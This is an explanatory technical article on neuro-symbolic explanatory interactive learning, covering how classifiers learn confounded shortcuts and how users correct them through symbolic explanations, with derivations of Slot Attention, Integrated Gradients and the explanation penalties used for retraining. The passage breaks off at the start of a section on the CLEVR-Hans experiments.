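# Correcting a Model's Concepts Through Its Explanations: Neuro-Symbolic Explanatory Interactive Learning

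## Right answers for wrong reasons, and correction through explanations

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person helps train a classifier by reviewing and correcting both its predictions and its explanations for them. Neuro-symbolic XIL uses models that first describe an image in named properties, such as "gray" or "cube", and then choose a label from that description. The explanations use the same names, so a person can correct them with a rule like "never use the color". The method addresses a common failure in machine learning, in which a model can give correct answers for reasons that have little to do with the task. The model's accuracy during development may not reveal this problem.

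A toy data set shows the failure. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and Color-MNIST is a version with colored digits. In the training images each digit has its own color, so all the nines share one, but in the test images that pairing no longer holds. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a small convolutional network (the standard kind of neural network for images) on this data. The network learned mostly the color, so it reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 23% on the test images, where random guessing among ten digits would give 10%.

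Researchers often compute a visual explanation, a map of which image regions mattered for a prediction. Stammer and colleagues used a method called Grad-CAM, which works on the network's last convolutional layer, where the values still form a grid over the image. It measures how strongly each channel of that layer affects the score of the chosen class. It then adds up the channels with those weights, keeps the positive part, and stretches the result to the size of the image, giving one number per location. In one test image, the network classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the color of the training nines. The map highlighted the pixels of the digit, which looked reasonable, so only someone who knew the training data could tell that color was the problem.

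To correct the network through this map, a person would usually use a feedback mask, a table of zeros and ones that marks each pixel as relevant or irrelevant. Marking the digit's pixels as irrelevant removes the shape along with the color, while marking them as relevant lets the network keep using the color. No other mask helps, because both features occupy the same pixels. Masking single color channels is hardly better, since a pixel's red, green and blue values record both the presence of ink and its color. Stammer and colleagues judged channel masking about as inconvenient as rebuilding the data set to break the pairing of digit and color. They also cite an earlier attempt by Laura Rieger and colleagues, in which a network trained with a penalty on its explanations reached 31% accuracy on a variant with inverted colors.

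### Confounders and shortcuts

The color in Color-MNIST is a confounder, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not define the class. A decision rule that uses a confounder is a shortcut, and it fails when the confounder is absent or changed. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, formalizes this by separating the input features that are relevant to solving the task as intended from those that are not. Any correlation between the label and an irrelevant feature is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when the model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

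Whether a feature is spurious depends on the intended task. The survey's running example is a set of photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. If the task is to recognize a bird by its body, the background is spurious. If the task is to sort birds by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the body is spurious. The images and labels are the same for both tasks, so a person has to specify which one is intended. This is the basic reason for including a person in the training loop.

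(The vocabulary is untidy. In causal inference a confounder is a common cause of two things, and the survey would like to reserve the word for that meaning. Papers on XIL generally use the looser sense given above. Many also speak of "Clever Hans" behavior, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was reacting to the questioner's facial expressions.)

Networks can learn shortcuts even when the proper features are available, because training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model reaches them. When the confounder is simpler or less noisy than the relevant features, the network tends to rely on it. Color-MNIST is an extreme case on both counts, since the color is constant within a class while handwriting varies between writers. Beyond toy datasets, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes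 predictors that rely on shortcuts as common in safety-critical medical tasks.

### The loop of explanation and correction

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) defines a model as accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and as right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned also generalize well and agree with what experts know. The paper's motivating example is a model, described earlier by Rich Caruana and colleagues, for deciding which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk of hospital readmission, because asthma patients in the records had received better care from the start and were readmitted less often. Using the model to ration care would have put patients with asthma in danger.

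Ross and colleagues let an expert mark input features as irrelevant, then penalized the model during training when its predictions were sensitive to them. They tested this on Decoy MNIST, in which every image has a small gray square in one corner. The shade of the square gives away the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The uncorrected network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. With masks marking the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST. However, the masks were fixed in advance, and Ross and colleagues left step-by-step guidance by a person to future work.

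Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, trace that kind of guidance to EluciDebug, an earlier email-sorting program that showed users which words drove its decisions and let them adjust the weights directly. This was feasible because the classifier was simple enough to have a readable weight for each word, which a deep network does not have.

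Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a loop that works for opaque models too, and gave the framework its name. They presented the work at a conference in 2019. Their algorithm, CAIPI, runs as follows:

1. The model picks an unlabeled case, typically one where a label would be most informative.
2. It predicts a label for that case.
3. An explanation method lists the parts of the input on which the prediction depended.
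4. The user supplies the correct label if the prediction is wrong, and marks any listed part that should not have mattered.
5. The model trains again with this feedback, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Without the explanations this would be ordinary active learning, in which a model asks for labels on chosen examples and the user learns nothing about how it decides. Explanations make a difference when the prediction is right and the reason is wrong. In active learning such a case passes without comment, because the label needs no correction. Here the user can object. (When the prediction itself is wrong, CAIPI asks only for the label. When prediction and explanation are both right, it asks for nothing.)

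CAIPI turns the user's objection into new training data. For each part of a case that the user marks as irrelevant, it makes a few copies of the case with the same label but random or substituted values in that part. A model that still depends on the part will get some of the copies wrong, so retraining pushes it towards other features. Because CAIPI changes only the data, it works with any kind of model. Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on images of clothing with decoy squares like those in Decoy MNIST. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per training image, and 85% with three, about the same as with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The corrections came from a simulated user who never missed a decoy, so these figures describe what correction can achieve with perfect feedback.

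The loop's best-known early application is in plant science. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They used small discs of leaf lying on agar, a nutrient gel, and imaged them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera. The network reached 99% accuracy, which seemed too good for a hard task. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on the agar for infected samples, even where spots were visible on the leaf. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently, but that signal came from the laboratory setup and would be no use in a field.

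A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team turned this judgment into masks for the images and retrained the network with a gradient penalty. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell from 99% to 95%. The team then tested the networks without the agar by replacing the background of the test images with average values. When they used the average of the whole image, the uncorrected network scored 50%, which is chance level for two classes, and the corrected one scored 82%. When they used the average of the background regions, the scores were 81% and 87%. The four-point loss on the original images seems acceptable, since some of that accuracy probably came from the agar. However, with ordinary color photographs, no setting of the penalty made the network ignore the background completely.

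### What pixel maps leave open

In these successes, the gray squares and the agar each lie in their own region of the image, so a mask can cover them without touching the relevant features. Stammer and colleagues compared the confounded image data sets then in use, and only Color-MNIST lacked this separation. The early XIL results on images therefore provide little evidence about confounders that share pixels with the relevant features.

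Schramowski and colleagues noted that XIL assumes faithful explanations as well as faithful feedback, which raises the question of whether the maps can be trusted. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about explanations in a controlled experiment. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it carried information about the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it did not appear at all. The networks from the first condition relied on the watermark: their area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark stopped predicting the class.

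The team then applied five popular methods for producing visual explanations. The watermark stood out in the maps for all the networks, with roughly twice the importance of an average pixel. Maps that reflected what a network had learned should have highlighted it mainly for the networks that used it. Depending on the method and the conditions compared, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 42% to 72% of the variation in its measured importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training accounted for at most 3%.

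A companion experiment by Clark and colleagues is closer to the Color-MNIST case. The task was to tell animals from vehicles, and the confounder was the lightness of the whole picture. The performance of networks that had learned this shortcut fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer correlated with the class. Lightness had its own input channel this time, so the explanation methods could in principle have singled it out. But for four of the five methods, the importance of that channel followed the brightness of the test image, regardless of what the network had learned. A highlighted region alone is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on it, though Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. The conclusion about the agar has separate support, because accuracy dropped when Schramowski and colleagues overwrote the agar.

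Even a faithful map can be ambiguous. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a map highlights a red sports car. The prediction may depend on the object being a car, being a sports car, or being red, and the user cannot forbid just one of these.

### Concepts as something to correct

A concept is a property shared by a set of things, such as "blue" or "cube", that a model represents and a person can name. Concepts that exclude one another form a concept category, such as color or shape. A neuro-symbolic model uses a neural network to turn raw input into symbols, then reasons over those symbols. In Stammer and colleagues' design, a concept module turns the image into a table with one row per object and entries for its size, shape, color, material and position. A reasoning module then predicts the class from the table alone. This module is also a neural network, so its reasoning need not involve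 explicit logical rules.

Such a model can still give a visual explanation, which shows where in the image it found each object. It can also give a symbolic explanation, which scores how much each concept of each object mattered for the prediction. Stammer and colleagues describe a class of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, where every large cube in the training images happens to be gray. The visual explanation highlights the cube, which is the right object. The symbolic explanation has separate entries for "cube" and "gray", and a high score on "gray" exposes the shortcut. The user can then set the feedback mask to forbid only that entry. The correction can apply to a single image, a class, or the whole data set, so the user doesn't have to repeat it for every image.

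The symbolic scores also call for some caution, because Stammer and colleagues compute them with Integrated Gradients, one of the five methods that did badly in the watermark experiment. That experiment used raw pixels, where a bright patch enters the calculation as a larger number. In the concept table, a color or shape that is present enters as a one, so brightness cannot inflate its score in the same way, though other distortions are possible.

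### Two places where an error can sit

Splitting the model in two also means that a wrong answer can come from either module. Suppose the model misclassifies a test scene from the cubes and cylinders example that contains a large blue cube. The concept module may have correctly entered "large, blue, cube" in the table, while the reasoning module goes wrong because its rule requires gray. Or the reasoning module may have the right rule, a large cube and a large cylinder, while the concept module has learned to treat gray as part of being a cube and enters the blue one as something else. Both errors produce the same wrong class label, but in the second case, correcting the reasoning module to ignore color would not help, because it already does.

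Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, built a general account of debugging on this distinction. They consider models that compute the score of a class as a weighted sum,

$$s_y = \sum_j w_j^{(y)} c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is how strongly concept $j$ is active in the image and $w_j^{(y)}$ is the weight of that concept for class $y$. An explanation has to show both factors, since either can be at fault. Good concepts suffice to determine the correct label, are roughly independent of each other, and mean something that a person can readily understand. Good weights rank the concepts by their relevance and give next to nothing to the irrelevant ones.

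In their procedure, the user first checks whether the model has a good set of concepts that is enough to reach the right label for the case at hand. If it does, the fault lies in the weights, and feedback such as "do not use gray" is the right fix. If it does not, the user has to correct the concepts themselves, for example by supplying labels for them or marking the image regions they should not depend on.

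Users can find it hard to check what a learned concept represents. A concept that responds to a yellow square might be tracking the color, the shape or both, and a few example images are not always enough to show which. The order of repair matters too, because if the concepts are still changing during training, an instruction not to use concept seven loses its meaning once concept seven represents something else. The model may also relearn the forbidden concept under another number.

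Early methods mostly corrected one kind of error and assumed the other was negligible. Stammer and colleagues trained their concept module beforehand, assumed its output was nearly perfect, and corrected only the reasoning module. Errors in the concept module remain a concern. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out that a symbolic explanation is faithful to the explicit reasoning step but does not explain how the neural part arrived at its symbols. A model can satisfy every rule and still attach the wrong meanings to its concepts, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut. A user who sees "cube" in an explanation therefore knows which symbol the reasoning module used, but still has to check whether the concept module's "cube" matches their own concept of one.

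## How correcting an explanation retrains a neuro-symbolic classifier

The classifier in *Right for the Right Concept* consists of two functions, one feeding the other. Stammer and colleagues write the concept module as $h$ and the reasoning module as $g$:

$$h(x)=\hat z,\qquad g(\hat z)=\hat y.$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\hat z$ is the table of objects and their concepts, and $\hat y$ holds the predicted probability of each class. The explanations work backward from the prediction. The symbolic explanation scores the table's entries, and the visual explanation then locates the high-scoring objects in the image. If a user disagrees with the scores, they mark which entries should or should not matter, and further training adjusts the weights of $g$ to fit those marks.

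For example, an invented scene contains a large gray cube, a large blue cylinder and a few small objects. It belongs to the class "large cube and large cylinder", whose confounder is the color gray. The model labels the scene correctly, but mostly because of the gray.

### From pixels to a table of objects

The concept module uses Slot Attention, a network component that separates an image into objects. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed it to work on the output of an ordinary convolutional network, which turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $f_1,\dots,f_N$, one per location, each with a code for its position. Slot Attention condenses these into a much shorter list of vectors $s_1,\dots,s_K$, called slots, and ideally each object gets its own slot. Stammer and colleagues used ten slots, enough for the ten objects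 in their most crowded scenes.

The slots start as random draws from a single distribution, and the module refines them in three rounds. Each round begins by comparing every location with every slot:

$$M_{nk}=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\,(W_K f_n)\cdot(W_Q s_k),\qquad B_{nk}=\frac{e^{M_{nk}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{nl}}}.$$

The learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_Q$ map features and slots to vectors of the same length $D$, so that a dot product can measure how well they match. $B_{nk}$ is the share of location $n$ assigned to slot $k$. The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of each location add up to one. If most of the cube's locations are assigned to one slot, little of the cube remains for the others. Locatello and colleagues describe this as competition between slots. If the sum ran over locations, as is more usual, all ten slots could represent the same conspicuous object and omit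 the rest of the picture.

Each slot then takes a weighted average of the features it has won,

$$u_k=\frac{\sum_n B_{nk}\,W_V f_n}{\sum_n B_{nk}},$$

where $W_V$ is another learned matrix, and a small recurrent network merges $u_k$ with the old slot to produce the new one. Because of the division, a slot on a large object does not receive a bigger update than a slot on a small one. The procedure is close to k-means clustering, in which each point goes to its nearest center and each center moves to the average of its points. The differences are that membership is fractional here, and that the network learns both the measure of similarity and the update.

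After the last round, a small classifier uses each slot to fill in one row of the table. The scenes come from CLEVR, a family of computer-generated images of simple solids with three shapes, two sizes, eight colors and two materials. Each row has 15 entries for these concepts and three for the object's position.

Training this classifier requires matching slots to labeled objects. Both come in an arbitrary order, so there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten slots with ten objects. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing, and the network learns from the errors that remain. Locatello and colleagues found that, after training, the attention shares picked out individual objects even though the labels don't include their outlines.

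Because the start is random, the cube may occupy row 3 on one pass and row 7 on the next. An instruction about "row 3" would be meaningless for another image, and perhaps for the same image on a second pass, so the user has to identify objects by description.

Before passing the table on, Stammer and colleagues rounded the highest value within each of shape, size and color to one and the rest to zero. The rounded table is easy to read, but picking the largest value has no usable gradient. Although Stammer and colleagues describe the architecture as differentiable from end to end, errors in the class label therefore cannot improve the concept module through the rounded entries. That module learned only from its earlier training, 2,000 passes over the original CLEVR images.

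### From the table to a class

The reasoning module must give the same answer whatever the order of the rows. A simple way is to process each row separately and then add or average the results. In theory that is enough, since any function of a set can take this form if the networks before and after the sum are flexible enough. But each row goes through the first network without information about the others, so relations between objects easily get lost.

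Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Set Transformer*, proposed using attention for both steps, and Stammer and colleagues adopted their design. Its basic operation is

$$\mathrm{Att}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V,$$

which gives every row of $Q$ a weighted average of the rows of $V$, with more weight on those whose counterparts in $K$ resemble it. Here $d$ is the length of the vectors that the operation compares. A "multihead" version runs several such operations side by side with separate learned matrices and combines the results. Lee and colleagues wrap it in a block with two inputs:

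$$H=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(X+\mathrm{Multihead}(X,Y,Y)\big),\qquad \mathrm{MAB}(X,Y)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(H+\mathrm{rFF}(H)\big).$$

LayerNorm rescales the values, and rFF is a small network that treats each row separately. Two uses of this block make up the module. In a set attention block, $\mathrm{SAB}(X)=\mathrm{MAB}(X,X)$, every object's row takes in information from all the rows. In pooling by multihead attention, $\mathrm{PMA}(Z)=\mathrm{MAB}(S,\mathrm{rFF}(Z))$, a learned vector $S$ gathers the whole set into a single summary. The reasoning module stacks them:

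$$g(\hat z)=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\mathrm{Linear}\big(\mathrm{PMA}(\mathrm{SAB}(\mathrm{SAB}(\hat z)))\big)\Big).$$

Lee and colleagues showed the benefit of attention on a toy task, finding the largest number in a set. A network that averaged over the elements was off by 2.13 on average, while the version with attention was off by 0.21. A network with the maximum already built in was off by 0.14.

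In the example, the first block can add to the cube's row the information that a large cylinder is also present, and the summary can then represent that both conditions hold. The confounder, "gray", can enter the summary in the same way because it is an entry like any other, and it appears in every training image of the class.

### Scoring the entries

To find out which entries a prediction depended on, Stammer and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the actual input with a baseline that carries no information. For the table, the baseline $\tilde z$ is all zeros. The score of entry $j$ is

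$$\mathrm{IG}_j(\hat z)=(\hat z_j-\tilde z_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g\big(\tilde z+\alpha(\hat z-\tilde z)\big)}{\partial \hat z_j}\,d\alpha,$$

where $g$ now stands for the output of the one class that needs explaining. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the whole table fades in from blank to its real values. At each point along the way, the method measures how strongly a small increase in entry $j$ would change the output. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the distance the entry has traveled. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually suffice.

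Averaging gradients along a path from the baseline solves a problem with plain gradients. For example, the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ seems irrelevant, even though it is the function's only input. The average slope on the path from the baseline at 0 to 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole output.

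The same accounting holds in general. Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(\hat z)=g(\hat z)-g(\tilde z).$$

Suppose a model has learned the example's correct rule as a product of four entries, the size and shape of the cube and of the cylinder. Each entry equals $\alpha$ along the path, so the slope for each is $\alpha^3$, which averages one quarter. Each of these entries therefore scores 0.25, and all others score zero. But a model that added a quarter of a point for each of the four entries would get identical scores, even though it would also give partial credit to a scene with no cylinder. The scores show which entries mattered but not how the model combined them. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between features.

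(One might ask why the Set Transformer's own attention weights would not serve as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues warn against this use of attention, because an input can usually influence the output by other routes as well. In the block above, $X$ also enters the sum directly, without passing through the attention.)

Stammer and colleagues keep only the positive scores. The formula they print for this step contains an error, both in the preprint and in the published version. It reads $\sum_j \min(\mathrm{IG}_j(\hat z),0)$, which would keep the negative scores and delete the positive ones, whereas the accompanying text asks for positive importance only. The summation sign cannot be right either, since it would merge all the scores into one number, and the later formulas need one per entry. The intended step must be

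$$\hat e^g_j=\max\big(\mathrm{IG}_j(\hat z),\,0\big).$$

In the example, suppose the cube scores 0.8 for "gray", 0.3 for "large" and 0.4 for "cube", while the cylinder scores 0.2 for "large" and 0.3 for "cylinder". All other entries score zero. (These scores add up to 2.0, more than completeness would normally allow for a probability, so assume they have been rescaled for display.) The user sees that the model relies most on the cube's "gray".

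### What an all-zero baseline hides

If a concept is absent, its entry is zero, so the factor $\hat z_j-\tilde z_j$ and the score are both zero, however heavily the network depends on the absence. For example, the model might assign a test scene with a large blue cube to another class because the cube is not gray. The cube's "gray" entry is zero, so "gray" cannot appear in the explanation.

Because of completeness, the scores account only for the difference between the network's outputs for the real table and the blank one. The missing influence is in what the network already predicts for a blank table, which is not attributed to any entry. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero, but a classifier whose probabilities sum to one cannot meet that condition for every class. With three classes, at least one must have a probability of a third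 or more for a blank table.

The cut at zero removes negative scores, which could otherwise reveal part of the dependence under another attribute. For example, the blue cube has a one under "blue", and that entry gets a negative score if the model treats blue as evidence against the class. A user therefore learns from these explanations what counted as evidence for a class, but almost nothing about the evidence against it.

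### From the scores back to the image

Stammer and colleagues treat explanation as a backward pass through the two modules. The reasoning module's explanation $\hat e^g$ depends on the predicted class, and the concept module's explanation $\hat e^h$ depends in turn on $\hat e^g$. For the second step they reuse the attention shares from Slot Attention. Let $B_k$ be the map of slot $k$, with one value per location, and let $\hat e^g_{kj}$ be the score of concept $j$ for the object in that slot. Then

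$$\hat e^h=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\begin{cases}B_k & \text{if } \max_j \hat e^g_{kj}\ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The map includes an object if its best-scoring concept reaches the threshold $t$. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 highlights both the cube and the cylinder, and a threshold of 0.5 leaves only the cube. The user can also choose by hand which objects to display.

The formula adds up the maps without weighting them by the scores, so the cube at 0.8 and the cylinder at 0.3 appear equally bright. If the threshold is so low that all ten slots are included, the picture becomes useless, because the shares of each location add up to one and every location looks the same.

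The map shows where a slot collected its features, so the user can match each row of the table to an object. The user cannot tell from the map why the concept module classified an object as a cube, because the map would look the same if the module had relied partly on the object's gray color.

### From a rule to a mask

The user can state feedback as a logical rule. Stammer and colleagues give the example "if an image belongs to class 1 then one object is a large cube", which they write as

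$$\forall\,img.\ isclass(img,1)\Rightarrow\exists\,obj.\,[\,in(obj,img)\wedge size(obj,large)\wedge shape(obj,cube)\,].$$

Applying such a rule $\varphi$ to an image means finding the objects in the table that fit it and, in those objects' rows, setting the mask to 1 at each entry the rule mentions. In the example scene, this rule marks "large" and "cube" in the gray cube's row. A second rule, about a large cylinder, marks two entries in the blue cylinder's row. An entry of the final mask is 1 if any rule marks it.

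The mask for image $i$ with class $c$ combines the rules for that image, for its class and for the whole data set:

$$A_i^s=A_i^{\text{sample}}\vee A_c^{\text{class}}\vee A^{\text{all}}.$$

A mask over pixels does not carry over to other images in this way, because the cube appears somewhere else in the next picture.

The "or" in the formula means that rules can add marks but never remove them, so a rule for all data allows no exceptions. In the dataset Stammer and colleagues built, one class consists of scenes with a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. A rule against using color, applied to all data, would forbid the colors that help define this class. The user can instead limit the rule to the class with the gray cubes, or forbid only "gray".

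Errors in the concept module also carry over to the masks. If the table lists the large cube as a cylinder, a rule about large cubes marks nothing. The experiments hardly tested this, since Stammer and colleagues assumed the table was nearly correct.

### Training on explanations

Retraining minimizes a sum of three terms, the usual classification error and one penalty for each kind of explanation:

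$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_v R_v+\lambda_s R_s,\qquad R_v=\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(\hat e^h_i,A^v_i),\qquad R_s=\sum_{i=1}^{N}r(\hat e^g_i,A^s_i).$$

$N$ is the number of images, $A_i^v$ is a mask over image regions, and $A_i^s$ is the mask over the table. The function $r$ measures how badly an explanation disagrees with a mask, and the weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_s$ set how much each disagreement counts. This is the form in the preprint. The published paper weights the visual term by $\lambda$ and the symbolic term by $1-\lambda$, but the experiments used symbolic weights of 10, 20 and 1,000, which fit only the preprint's version. Stammer and colleagues used only the symbolic term when they corrected the neuro-symbolic model.

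Minimizing such a penalty requires an extra derivative. Ordinary training computes how the output changes with each weight $\theta$. The explanation $\hat e^g$ consists of slopes of $g$ with respect to the table, so training must now also compute how those slopes change with the weights, which involves terms like $\partial^2 g/\partial\theta\,\partial\hat z_j$. Explanation software doesn't normally support this, because it discards the record of how the scores were computed. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting published their code with a copy of Captum, a library of explanation methods, in which they changed one line to keep the gradients of the explanations available.

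The sum includes the classification error because a model could have suitable scores, and so a low explanation penalty, but still predict the wrong labels. However, the two terms conflict, because gray helps to predict the class in the training images and the classification error therefore still rewards its use. The weight on the penalty determines which term has the greater effect.

### "Use these": squared error

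If the user marks what the model should rely on, a one in the mask means "relevant". Stammer and colleagues then penalize the squared distance between mask and scores, averaged over the images:

$$\frac{\lambda_s}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\big(A_{id}-\hat e^g_{id}\big)^2,$$

where $d$ runs over all $D$ entries of the table. In the invented example, the user marks the four entries for size and shape with a one and leaves "gray" at zero:

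| Object | Entry | Score | Mask | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gray cube | gray | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Large gray cube | large | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Large gray cube | cube | 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Large blue cylinder | large | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Large blue cylinder | cylinder | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| **Sum** | | | | **2.62** |

All other entries have a score and a mask of zero, so they add nothing. Training can lower the sum by reducing the score of "gray" or by raising the scores of the four relevant entries. The relevant entries contribute 1.98 to the sum, while the confounder, "gray", contributes only 0.64. A model that raised the four scores to one and left "gray" at 0.8 would therefore remove three quarters of the penalty.

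Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* that rewarding the right features does not guarantee that a confounder loses its influence. They compared XIL methods on images of clothing with decoy squares in the corners. Without correction, a network reached 58.3% accuracy on test images. A method that rewarded attention to the right regions left accuracy at 58.2%, while one that penalized attention to the wrong regions raised it to 89.4%. On handwritten digits with the same kind of decoy, the reward worked much better, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%.

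Stammer and colleagues call their squared error the HINT loss, after a method from Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues' *Taking a HINT* (2019), but the original method compares rankings instead of values. Selvaraju and colleagues trained models to answer questions about pictures, and compared how important each image region was to the model with the importance people had given it. The human scores lay between zero and one, while the model's had no upper limit, so comparing the values directly made little sense. Their loss adds up the differences between the model's scores over pairs of regions that the model ranks in the opposite order to people.

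In the example, "gray" outranks all four relevant entries, by 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, so the ranking loss is 2.0. This loss would drop to zero once "gray" scored lower than each of the four, even if the model still made some use of it. The squared error penalizes "gray" until its score reaches zero, but it needs scores on a meaningful scale. A model with the perfect rule from earlier, whose four entries each score 0.25, would still have a squared error of $4\times0.75^2=2.25$, almost as much as the faulty model in the table. Dividing all scores by the largest one would fix this, but the loss as printed doesn't include that step.

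Feedback through the squared error works only on concepts that are present and already count in favor of the class. If the user marks an absent concept as relevant, its score is zero whatever the weights are, so the penalty stays at one and provides no gradient for training. The same happens when the cut has turned a negative score into zero.

It also requires the user to know a lot. The simulated users in these experiments knew the complete rule for every class. A real user with that knowledge could write the rule as a short program over the table and would not need a learned reasoning module. Friedrich and colleagues note that people generally find it easier to say what is wrong than what is right, partly because the irrelevant regions of an image are usually much larger than the relevant ones.

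### "Never use this": the gradient penalty

For a rule like "never use gray", Stammer and colleagues switched to the penalty that Ross and colleagues had developed for pixels and words, and applied it to the entries of the table:

$$\lambda_s\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(A_{id}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\hat z_{id}}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log\hat y_{ic}\right)^2,$$

with $c$ running over the $C$ classes. The mask now has the opposite meaning, so a one marks an entry as irrelevant. Entries with a zero cost nothing, and the model may use them or not.

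Ross and colleagues had also considered forcing the gradients of relevant features to be large, but decided against it. When a model is confident, small changes to its input should hardly matter, so even relevant features should have small gradients. When it is less confident, nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is always zero. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked features because people make mistakes in their masks, and a penalized model can still use a wrongly marked feature if the data support it.

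The sum of logarithms looks odd, and Ross and colleagues justify it mainly by saying that it worked best. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose there are three classes, and "gray" raises the raw score of the first class with slope $a$ and leaves the other two alone. If the first class has probability $p$, then the slope of that probability is $a\,p(1-p)$, while the slope of the summed logarithms is $a(1-3p)$. At $p=0.99$ the former has almost vanished, at about $0.01a$, but the latter is still close to $-2a$. A model that has learned a shortcut is typically very confident on its training images, and a penalty on plain probabilities would barely register there. (The summed version has its own gap at $p=1/3$, where the model is undecided between the three classes and the slope is zero regardless of $a$.)

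Under a global rule against gray, the mask has a one in the "gray" column for every object in every image, including the blue cylinder. The cylinder's "gray" entry is zero, so Integrated Gradients would always give it a score of zero. The gradient penalty can still act on it, because the gradient measures how the prediction would change if the cylinder became slightly gray. Ross and colleagues saw the same effect in text, where gradients picked out words that were not in a document but would have changed the prediction if added.

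In the example, suppose the gradient is 0.9 at the cube's "gray" entry and 0.6 at the cylinder's, and ignore the small objects. The penalty before weighting is $0.81+0.36=1.17$, and almost a third of it comes from the cylinder, which is not gray. Training therefore has to make the classifier less sensitive to the "gray" entry of every object in the table, which is closer to the meaning of "never" than lowering one score on one cube. The penalty doesn't include the size and shape entries, so the user doesn't need to know the correct rule.

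The user sees scores from Integrated Gradients, which depend on the whole path from the blank table to the actual values, while the penalty depends only on the slope at the actual values. Since the rounded entries are always zero or one, a network could in principle satisfy the penalty and still use the concept. For example, the curve $3x^2-2x^3$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ but is flat at both ends. If the network's response to "gray" had this shape, the penalty would be zero despite the network's complete dependence on gray. Integrated Gradients would reveal this dependence by giving "gray" a high score.

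A network could also rely on color in a way that neither measure would detect. Each object has exactly one of eight colors, so an object that is none of the other seven must be gray. A network could ignore the "gray" column and subtract something for each of the other seven colors, and it would distinguish gray cubes from the rest just as well as before. The gradient on "gray" would be zero. For a gray cube, the entries for the other seven colors are zero, so they would receive no score. For a blue cube, "blue" would get a negative score, which would be set to zero. Forbidding the whole color category for the affected class prevents this, and it takes no extra effort from the user because color is irrelevant to a class of large cubes and large cylinders.

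Neither trick need occur in practice, and the global rule against gray did improve accuracy on unconfounded test scenes, so the network cannot have relied fully on either. But a low penalty is weak evidence by itself. Friedrich and colleagues trained a network with the penalty of Ross and colleagues, then measured how much of several kinds of explanation still fell on the decoys. On the digits, the share for input gradients, which the penalty directly suppresses, fell from 23.1% to 0.0%. For LIME, a method that perturbs parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, it fell only from 59.8% to 32.1%. Test accuracy was 98.8%, the same as for a network that had never seen a decoy, so much of the remaining 32.1% probably reflects the imprecision of LIME. Accuracy on images without the confounder could show whether the network still relies on the decoys. For the gray cubes, the equivalent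 test uses scenes in which the large cube comes in every color.

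## What the CLEVR-Hans experiments showed

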